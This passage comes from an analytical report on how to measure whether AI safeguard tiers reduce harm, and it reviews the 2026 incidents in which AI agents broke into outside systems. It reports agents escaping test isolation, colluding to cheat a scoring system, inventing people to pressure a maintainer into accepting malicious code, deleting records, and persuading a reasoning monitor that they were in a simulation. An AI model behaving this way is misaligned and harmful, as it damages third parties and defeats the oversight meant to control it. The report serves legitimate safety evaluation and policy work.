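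Monitoring also varies. In June, Anthropic required customers of both versions to let it keep their traffic for 30 days so it could look for misuse the filters had missed. From September, eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 with no retention while they waited for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer handles human review under that system. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version released in November requires 30-day retention by default, but eligible cyber customers can keep existing no-retention terms. Two customers with the same amount of misuse could therefore have quite different records.

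Even a complete log would need interpretation, because a working exploit is the intended result when a vetted penetration tester requests it but at least a near-miss when an unvetted user obtains it.

Finally, people whom Fable refuses can switch to another model. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, attacked Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, the testers never obtained a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions they got one with the help of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. In three of those, the weaker model assembled the exploit from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable had written. A log would include Fable's involvement only if it listed every model used, rather than just the one that finished the exploit. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which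 case Fable added little.

Medical researchers handle a similar problem with intention-to-treat analysis, which counts each patient's outcome under the treatment first assigned, even if the patient later switched. The equivalent here is to count harm by everyone who started with Fable, whichever model they ended up using. Anthropic can track a request that moves from Fable to Opus, but it can't track a user who moves to another company's model.

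### Other accidents of timing and place

The suspension can't compare the two versions' safeguards because it removed both versions at once. At most, it could show whether harm changes when the model disappears. It suits that test in some ways, because access ended for everyone within hours and a reported jailbreak prompted it rather than a rise in attacks. But Fable had been available for only three days. If the world recorded about 100 relevant attacks a day, varying only by chance, comparing the three days before the suspension with the 18 days during it could reveal only a change of more than about 12%. Attackers may also wait months before using an exploit.

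The August change to Fable 5's biology filters is more promising because it affected one model with largely the same users before and after, which avoids most of the problems of comparing Fable with Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, though Anthropic gives that figure only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. But there was little reason to expect the change to affect harm. At launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. If misuse didn't rise after such questions were unblocked, that would be no evidence about the virology filters, which stayed in place. Anthropic loosened its filters again in September and November,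 but it released new models on the same days, so either could explain a change in misuse.

The rule that limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations might be useful in the way that travel time was in the neonatal studies. A foreign organisation that would have passed the vetting had to use Fable for a reason unrelated to how carefully it behaves, so researchers could compare it with a similar American organisation. But they would have few pairs to compare, and attackers and reporting laws also differ between countries.

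### Confounding by indication in numbers

Most safeguard tiers have no model in common, so confounding by indication distorts their records. In medicine, an indication is the reason for giving a treatment, and here it is the model's dangerous capability.

Suppose a weak model under basic safeguards causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 attempts at misuse. A strong model would cause harm in 10 under the same safeguards, so the developer releases it under strict safeguards. These reduce the figure to 2. The strict tier has twice the harm rate of the basic tier, even though strict safeguards prevent 80% of the harm the strong model would have caused under basic ones.

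Detection bias widens the gap. For example, monitoring under the basic tier might find 30% of incidents, while the closer monitoring under the strict tier might find 90%.

| Model and safeguards | Harm per 10,000 attempts | Share detected | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, basic safeguards | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Strong model, basic safeguards | 10 | Never released | None |
| Strong model, strict safeguards | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

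The strict tier's recorded rate is six times the basic tier's. That ratio is the product of three others:

recorded ratio = danger of the strong model relative to the weak one × share of harm that the strict safeguards let through × ratio of detection rates

6 = 10 × 0.2 × 3.

An evaluator has to know the other two factors to recover the 0.2. A developer could measure the detection ratio by staging 200 realistic misuse sessions under each tier, without telling the monitoring team, and counting how many the team finds. If the team found 60 under the basic tier and 180 under the strict one, dividing the recorded rates by 30% and 90% would give the true rates of 1 and 2. Staged sessions may be easier to spot than those of a careful criminal, which matters most if the resulting error differs between tiers.

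The danger ratio is much harder to measure, because it depends on the missing row, a strong model released under basic safeguards. Given the same records, the strict tier removed 60% of the harm if the strong model is five times as dangerous as the weak one, but none if it is only twice as dangerous. An evaluator who doesn't know which ratio is right can't say whether the strict tier works, however many incidents the records contain.

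Fable and Mythos are valuable because both tiers use the same model, which sets the danger ratio to 1. The two tiers still need similar users and monitoring.

### Staggered rollout

A developer could roll out a stricter filter to groups of customers in random order over, say, eight weeks. Each week, researchers would compare the groups that have the filter with those still waiting. Randomizing the order prevents the developer from starting with the riskiest customers. A new attack that appears in week five would reach groups with and without the filter in the same week.

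The ethical objection is that the last groups to get the safeguard, and anyone their members might harm, go without a protection that already exists. But developers often phase in changes anyway. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in stages, and it applied one of its defences against distillation to new accounts first. Where a delay is unavoidable, a random order leaves no more people waiting than any other order. In an emergency, such as a spreading universal jailbreak, the developer should instead release the fix to everyone as fast as it can.

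The groups may not stay separate, because one attacker can hold accounts in several of them. Anthropic says distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. Suppose two equal groups would each have 100 successful attacks without the new filter, and the filter cuts this to 20 in the first group. If half of the 80 blocked attackers then succeed through accounts in the second group, the totals are 20 and 140. Comparing the groups would make it look as if the filter had prevented 86% of successful attacks, but the overall total fell by only 20%, from 200 to 160. Assigning whole organisations with verified identities to each group would reduce this leakage, but would leave out the anonymous users who worry developers most.

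Anthropic could apply the same idea to Mythos. If more qualified organisations apply than it can admit at once, it could set the order by lottery and compare those admitted with those still using Fable. Limiting each lottery to applicants with equally urgent needs would keep a hospital's defenders from waiting behind less urgent applicants. Vetted organisations cause so little harm that the comparison would probably find none in either group. The lottery would be better at measuring the benefits of the looser filters, such as flaws found and repaired.

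### Random settings above a safe minimum

A filter's threshold sets how suspicious a conversation must look before the filter blocks it. The developer could choose the loosest threshold it considers safe, then randomly assign accounts to that threshold or a stricter one. Monitors who don't know which threshold each account has would judge the outcomes, so a preference for one threshold couldn't influence their judgments.

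People may object to being experimented on, especially in secret. Anthropic learned this when it planned to degrade Fable 5's answers, without telling users, on requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within about a day of launch, Anthropic switched to visible downgrades. A trial could avoid that complaint if the developer announced that settings vary and told users whenever another model answered them. The developer would still keep each account's setting private so that attackers couldn't choose the looser one.

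Anthropic has already given a looser filter to every customer, which is a fair reply to those who will object that no customer should get a looser filter than necessary. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did, and that Anthropic considers the new version's safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic had applied the looser filter to a random half of accounts for the first month, it would have exposed fewer people to any mistake and could have checked its claim of equal robustness.

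The safe minimum makes the trial ethical but also makes a difference between the groups harder to detect. If harm occurred in 10 of 10,000 attempts in one group and 2 of 10,000 in the other, a standard formula gives about 14,700 attempts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But no responsible developer would allow the higher rate. If the minimum already keeps harm to 2 in 10,000 and the stricter setting lowers it to 1.5, the trial needs about 1.1 million attempts per group, counting only serious attempts at misuse.

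Counting near-misses would make the trial feasible. If attackers get past the filter in 2% of attempts at the minimum setting and 1.5% at the stricter one, about 10,800 attempts per group are enough. The trial would then measure how often attackers bypass the filter, not how much harm results.

### Either side of a threshold

Researchers can also use a cut-off that already exists. Cases just above the cut-off are nearly the same as cases just below it, so if a rule treats the two groups differently, a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

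Far too few models are near any capability threshold for this design to work, and developers don't follow the thresholds strictly. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, noted that it was approaching the higher one, and added filters to the public version anyway. The threshold alone did not decide the protections, so comparing models on either side of it would reveal little.

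A filter's blocking threshold is a better place to look, because a popular model handles a huge number of conversations. If a filter scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks those at 80 or above, requests scoring 79 and 80 are about equally suspicious, but Fable answers those at 79 and Opus answers those at 80. If reviewers found usable harmful help in 3% of conversations just below the threshold and 1% just above it, blocking would have removed about two-thirds of the harmful help among requests near the threshold. For a two-stage filter like Fable's, researchers would need the combined score that determines the final decision.

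Attackers could spoil the comparison by rewording a request until it scores 79. Researchers can check for an unusual cluster of scores just below the threshold, and they can use only each user's first request. The estimate unavoidably applies only to borderline requests, not to blatant ones scoring 99, but borderline requests are the right ones to study when a developer is deciding whether to tighten or loosen the filter a little.

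This design changes nobody's safeguards, so the main ethical objection concerns privacy. Someone has to examine what customers wrote, which isn't possible for customers with no-retention terms. Anthropic partly addressed the privacy concern when it tested Fable 5.1's filters. It sampled real traffic and had a model grade it, using an aggregation method that it says preserves users' privacy. The same procedure could grade conversations under both levels of safeguards, provided that people check a sample of the grades and that each conversation's safeguard level is hidden from the grading model.

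## The agent breaches of 2026 as outcome data

Until developers run trials like these, checking safeguard tiers against outcomes means relying on real incidents. The best documented are the breaches of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, or acted against them, without permission. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists most of them. The best known took place at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. They found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then worked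 together for days to make the scoring system accept it.

The tables combine the news agency's list with the developers' reports and, for India, Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026). "Not stated" marks details missing from these accounts.

| Breach | Happened | Found | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or soon after | Anthropic |
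| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | May | Not stated (public 18 September) | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Not stated (public 24 September) | Apparently OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police website | 18 July | Not stated (public 9 October) | Not stated |
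| UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | UK AISI |
| Meta, one company | Not stated | Not stated (public 5 August) | Not stated |
| Unnamed developers, Indian organisations | Not stated | Not stated (public 15 October) | The developers |

| Breach | Safeguards in force | What failed | Harm | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Release safeguards off | Isolation from the internet | Access to third parties' systems | Partly known |
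| Three organisations | Safety training on, release safeguards off | Isolation, the models' judgement | Access to all three; data taken from at least two | Partly known |
| Google | Not stated | Isolation | Access to three companies | Not stated |
| Medicare portal | Not stated | Not stated | Access to aggregate data, no personal information | Not stated |
| Hugging Face | Isolation and monitoring on, release safeguards off | Isolation, response to alerts, the models' judgement | Credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories taken | 1,200 agents on the board, total runs not stated |
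| Philadelphia | Not stated | The model's judgement | False tip about a murder, marked as spam | Not stated |
| UK AISI | Classifiers off, internet access allowed | The models' judgement | None found | 122 runs |
| Meta | Not stated | Isolation | Access to one company | Not stated |
| India | Not stated | Not stated | Agents read confidential records | Not stated |

The Associated Press also lists attempts that apparently failed. Transluce, a research lab, found crude attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

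### Breaches come to light when somebody looks

The public learned of all these breaches after mid-July, although the earliest happened in January. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its records because of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and found the three incidents within two days. Google disclosed its breaches after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. A chart by disclosure date would show a sudden wave in the second half of the year, even though the breaches occurred over seven months.

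No breach in the tables has a known date after July, but it is too early to credit the controls that developers tightened in August. Anthropic took about three months to find the April breach and at least seven to find the January one, so breaches from the autumn may not have been discovered yet.

Victims seldom noticed the breaches. Hugging Face detected its own, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs, and CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, said that none of the affected Indian organisations had detected the intrusions. The number of known breaches therefore depends on how hard developers search and how much they disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the public cases are only some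 of the incidents.

Developers may revise their explanations too. In July Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. By September, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 had reasoned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model largely carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The September account also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July account did not mention. Someone classifying the incidents in August would have recorded a misconfigured network as the main failure, but by October would have added a badly behaved model and more harm.

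Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July in their investigation of the breach. Yet OpenAI's technical report describes agents getting unauthorised internet access on 26 May, around the time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the agents but advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. A calibration would need these near-misses, but they fell outside the period that the independent investigators covered.

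### Testing with the release safeguards off

Most of the breaches happened while developers or their contractors were testing models. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran its cyber evaluation without the classifiers it uses in its products. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic's four break-ins, UK AISI's case and the Google and Meta cases all came from cybersecurity tests. The false tip in Philadelphia came from a model that was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages, apparently not at a customer's request.

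Many of the protections in a safeguard tier take effect only on release. In July OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical, the level at which it requires safeguards during development, and Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers protect the released product. A breach by a model assigned to a strict tier is therefore weak evidence that the tier failed, because most of its safeguards may have been off. The breaches are much stronger evidence of a gap in coverage, since they show that a model can harm outsiders before release.

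Mythos 5 is a partial exception. Its vetted customers also use it without Fable 5's classifiers, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out, so UK AISI's test was closer to normal use than the phrase "classifiers disabled" suggests.

To see whether its release safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it reported in July had they been on, Anthropic ran them on the incident records. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and a second set of classifiers, which stops dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. OpenAI reports that its product guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

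These results are plausible, since developers designed the classifiers to stop hacking. The classifiers blocked all three incidents, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Replaying an old record also can't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked, and these agents were very persistent.

### One contractor's mistake

Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, is quoted in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* as saying that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended." An Irregular spokesperson told the Associated Press that Meta's case involved the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

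The breaches of at least seven organisations may therefore trace back to one error, much as many faulty smartcard certificates traced back to one library. Each breach counts towards the total harm, but together they may count as a single failure in an estimate of how often test isolation fails. They also can't show whether one company's models are safer than another's, because Irregular's error gave all the models a way out.

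### The same breaches over different denominators

Anthropic has published more about exposure than the other developers, but its figures do not give a usable rate. In July it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. The fourth incident was in runs that the first search had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the rate appears almost 3,000 times lower even though the number of known breaches had risen.

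The useful rate is how often a model attacks outsiders when it has a hacking task and an open connection that nobody intended, and neither figure measures it. Anthropic has not published the number of such runs. If there were only 700, the seven that attacked outsiders would put the rate at 1%. Those seven are also not independent, because four of them attacked the same company in the same test.

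The 1,200 agents at Hugging Face are an even worse denominator, because they shared discoveries through the message board and so took part in one event rather than 1,200 separate trials.

### Ten runs out of 122

UK AISI's test is the only case with a clear denominator. UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds, so we can separate its results from those of the other models.

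| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how often AISI happened to run each model. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been about 21%.

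The intervals assume independent runs, but some agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI says the unsanctioned actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. If the nine Mythos 5 runs had only three independent origins, the rate of independent cases would be 3 in 43, or 7%, with an interval from about 2% to 19%, and would no longer be clearly different from GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

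The set-up may also have raised the rate. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its remit. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet connection. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehaviour.

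These data still don't show how safeguard tiers compare, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and the table compares models only under that one permissive setting. Anthropic's later replays have the same limitation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a chosen point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to attack, but it doesn't show how much any safeguard would have helped.

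AISI could compare tiers by running Mythos 5 with and without classifiers on a sealed copy of the network. If classifiers cut the rate of misbehavior from 21% to 2%, about 40 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they only halved it, AISI would need about 185 runs in each group. Classifiers like Fable's might block the hacking challenge itself, which would lower the rate without showing whether safeguards restrain an agent during permitted work. To test that, AISI would have to set a task that the classifiers allow.

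### Scoring a near-miss

The maintainer's refusal made the worst of AISI's cases a near-miss. Counting it the same as a harmless probe of a website would discard most of the information it contains. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with reactors, where serious accidents are very rare but equipment faults are common. Since 1979 its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has scored such faults by how close they came to damaging a reactor's core.

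Analysts start with a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures leading to core damage and gives each failure a probability. They set the failure probability to 1 for everything that failed in the event and leave the remaining protections at their usual failure rates. The result is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. If equipment was out of order but was never needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event that scores at least one in a million is generally a precursor, and one that scores at least one in 1,000 is a significant precursor.

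Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator fails 1 time in 20, and the last means of cooling fails 1 time in 100, the score is 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000. Analysts would raise the score if the first generator failed for a reason that could also affect the second, such as bad fuel. This method weights each event separately, whereas Short used one ratio, of signals passed at danger to accidents, for every signalling failure.

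### A trial score for the Hugging Face breach

To score an AI breach, we first need an equivalent of core damage. For Hugging Face, a reasonable equivalent is a harmful change by the agents reaching the many people who use its models, data or code. The breach did not go that far. The agents proposed a change to private code, but it never reached production.

By then the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The models' own restraint, the isolation of the test environment and OpenAI's response to alerts had all failed, so each gets a failure probability of 1. The release classifiers also get a 1, because OpenAI had switched them off. Four steps remained between the breach and the worse outcome. The probabilities below are invented, since nobody has measured them.

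| Remaining step | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents try to spread a harmful change | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Hugging Face contains them too late | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |
| The change gets past review | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Users' own defences miss it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 |
| All four | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 400 | 1 in 6 |

On the nuclear scale, the optimistic score is too low to count as a precursor, and the pessimistic one is more than 160 times the threshold for a significant precursor. This range is too wide to compare one year's breaches with another's. Nuclear analysts can narrow the range because they have failure records for pumps, valves and generators from thousands of reactor-years. The agents at Hugging Face also looked for a way around the next protection, which reactor equipment doesn't do, so an agent that has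 beaten three protections may be more likely than usual to beat the fourth.

Developers could narrow some of these ranges by using replays like Anthropic's to estimate how often an agent attempts the next step from a given point. Organisations could also test their reviewers by submitting flawed but harmless changes, with the agreement of whoever runs the project, and counting how many get through. Scoring is worth doing even before these measurements exist, because the investigator must list the remaining protections and explain why the breach stopped where it did.

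The method can also adjust the score of a breach in testing to account for the safeguards a released model would have. If the release classifiers miss 1 in 20 attacks of this kind, the middle score falls from 1 in 400 to 1 in 8,000. But that twentyfold reduction comes entirely from the miss rate we assumed. Precursor scoring can convert a miss rate into a chance of harm, but somebody has to measure the rate first, with agents as persistent as those at Hugging Face and in a test environment that is actually sealed.

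## Incident reporting laws and the data a calibration needs

Nuclear analysts can estimate how often pumps and valves fail partly because plant operators have to report faults. AI developers now have reporting duties too. The European Union's rules have applied to the largest general-purpose models since August 2025, California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's take effect in January 2027. Whether these reports could be used to test safeguard tiers depends on what developers must include in them.

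### The minimum record

A calibration study needs a record of each incident and near-miss, plus figures on ordinary use.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | What happened, when it began, who suffered harm and how much, on a scale fixed in advance |
| Near-misses | The same details when a protection failed but no harm followed, and which protections remained |
| Model and capability | The exact version and its results on tests for each capability threshold |
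| Tier and settings | The tier the developer's policy assigned, and which safeguards were actually on |
| Layer that failed | Each safeguard the event got past, and the one that stopped it, if any |
| Detection | Who noticed, by what means, and how long after the event began |
| Shared cause | A label linking events that stem from one mistake or one technique |
| Exposure | Sessions, attempts or agent runs under each tier and setting, including those without an incident |

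The tier and the settings need separate entries because a model's usual safeguards may be off during testing, as they were in most of the 2026 breaches. To deal with confounding by indication, researchers also need to know how capable the model is. They need the label for shared causes so that they don't count one contractor's error as seven independent failures.

Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of exposure, most of which incident forms miss because it consists of sessions in which nothing went wrong. The developer would have to report totals regularly, such as the number of agent runs each month under each model and setting. A developer that wants to keep its traffic secret could instead supply a random sample, as epidemiologists do in case-control studies. Suppose 20 incidents occur under the strict tier and 20 under the basic one, and a random sample of 400 ordinary sessions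 contains 320 from the strict tier and 80 from the basic one. The strict tier has four times the use but the same number of incidents, so its incident rate is a quarter of the basic tier's.

The sampled sessions would need to include the same details of model and settings as the incidents so that researchers could compare them. This method gives the ratio of harm rates between tiers but not the rates themselves, so it could test whether a stricter tier lowers harm but not whether harm stays below a stated figure.

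### Reportable incidents in California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
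- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident);
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

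Only the deception category can cover an event that harms nobody. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. If someone stole the weights of a model that could help with a biological attack, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until it led to injury or death. The change was unfortunate for calibration because it removed many near-misses from the record.

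A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

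New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition and four fields. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

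A shorter deadline helps the authorities respond but does little for researchers, who can wait a few weeks for an accurate account. Early accounts often need revising, as Anthropic's did after July. Both states let developers amend their reports when they learn more, but neither requires them to, so the original explanation could stay on file uncorrected for years.

The summer's breaches showed how little the definition covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that none of the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed triggered California's law. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The breach arguably belonged in the deception category, because the agents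 worked around OpenAI's controls during a hacking test that was not designed to elicit deception. But a regulator who reads the category narrowly could reasonably ask whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An incident that badly injures one person or heavily damages one business could therefore qualify.

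The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other kinds of harm. They update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, so later reports can correct a first account that has become outdated.

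European reports should also contain much more. Under the Code, they cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Developers also report connected patterns from their monitoring, which can include data on near-misses. But near-misses appear only as background to a serious incident. If a safeguard fails a hundred times and luck prevents harm every time, the developer has no incident report in which to include those failures.

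It is less clear how far the European rules cover breaches like those of 2026. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches seems to fit them. But the Act exempts research, testing and development on models before a company places them on the market, and the Hugging Face breach came mainly from an unreleased prototype.

### Field by field

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
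|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | In the description | In the description | Yes |
| Near-misses | Only some deception by models | Only some deception by models | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Model | Not a required field | Not a required field | Yes |
| Tier and settings | No | No | Only where relevant to the cause |
| Layer that failed | No | No | Yes, in the analysis of the cause |
| How detected | No | No | Not a required field |
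| Exposure | No | No | No |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate |
| Summary | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | None required |

None of the three requires exposure data, so researchers couldn't calculate a rate from their reports alone. The missing capability field is easier to fix. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, so if an incident report named the model, the state could look up the capability information there. A model that is never released has no such public summary. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from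 internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Regulators could ask for the number of agent runs in the same document.

### The first summaries

No official summary of incident reports exists under these laws as of December 2026. California's first is due from 1 January 2027 and goes to the legislature and governor. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York follows a year later with a similar summary and exemption.

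California's first summary may report almost no incidents, because state officials think the best-known breach of the year fell below the reporting threshold. A count of zero would not necessarily mean that 2026 was a safe year. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing," according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and no court has yet tested the claims.

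The summaries must also be anonymised and aggregated, which conflicts with sorting incidents by tier. A count of "three incidents under ASL-3" would identify Anthropic, because no other developer uses that name. The state could instead sort incidents into categories that apply to every company, such as whether classifiers were on and whether the model could reach the internet. These categories would also be more useful to researchers than the companies' own labels, which mean different things from one company to another and change with each version of a policy.

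Proposed changes to incident reporting could improve the data. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November, which would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not law. Anthropic and OpenAI told California in October that they support wider reporting, including cases in which a model bypasses safeguards or acts outside its authority, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Wider reporting of this kind would add many near-misses to the data.

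New York may not need another law to collect exposure figures and safeguard settings. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department could probably use that power to ask for both, though a developer might object that traffic figures are trade secrets. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says that California will need to ensure that developers report sufficient information on serious incidents. On that view the gaps are faults in a first version, but nobody can calculate an incident rate for a year that has no exposure figure.

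### What auditors could add

Every reporting law depends on the developer to notice an incident and decide that it qualifies. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is the first law in the United States to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California has since passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

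A compliance audit produces only process evidence. But an auditor with access to the company's logs could also check whether its incident count is complete, much as Canadian inspectors compare a laboratory's own log with its reports to the government. For example, the auditor could check a random sample of 200 monitoring alerts that the company had dismissed for reportable incidents. If there were none, the auditor could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the company had wrongly dismissed no more than 1.5% of the alerts it dismissed. The auditor could confirm the exposure totals on the same visit. Neither check would find events that raised no alert.

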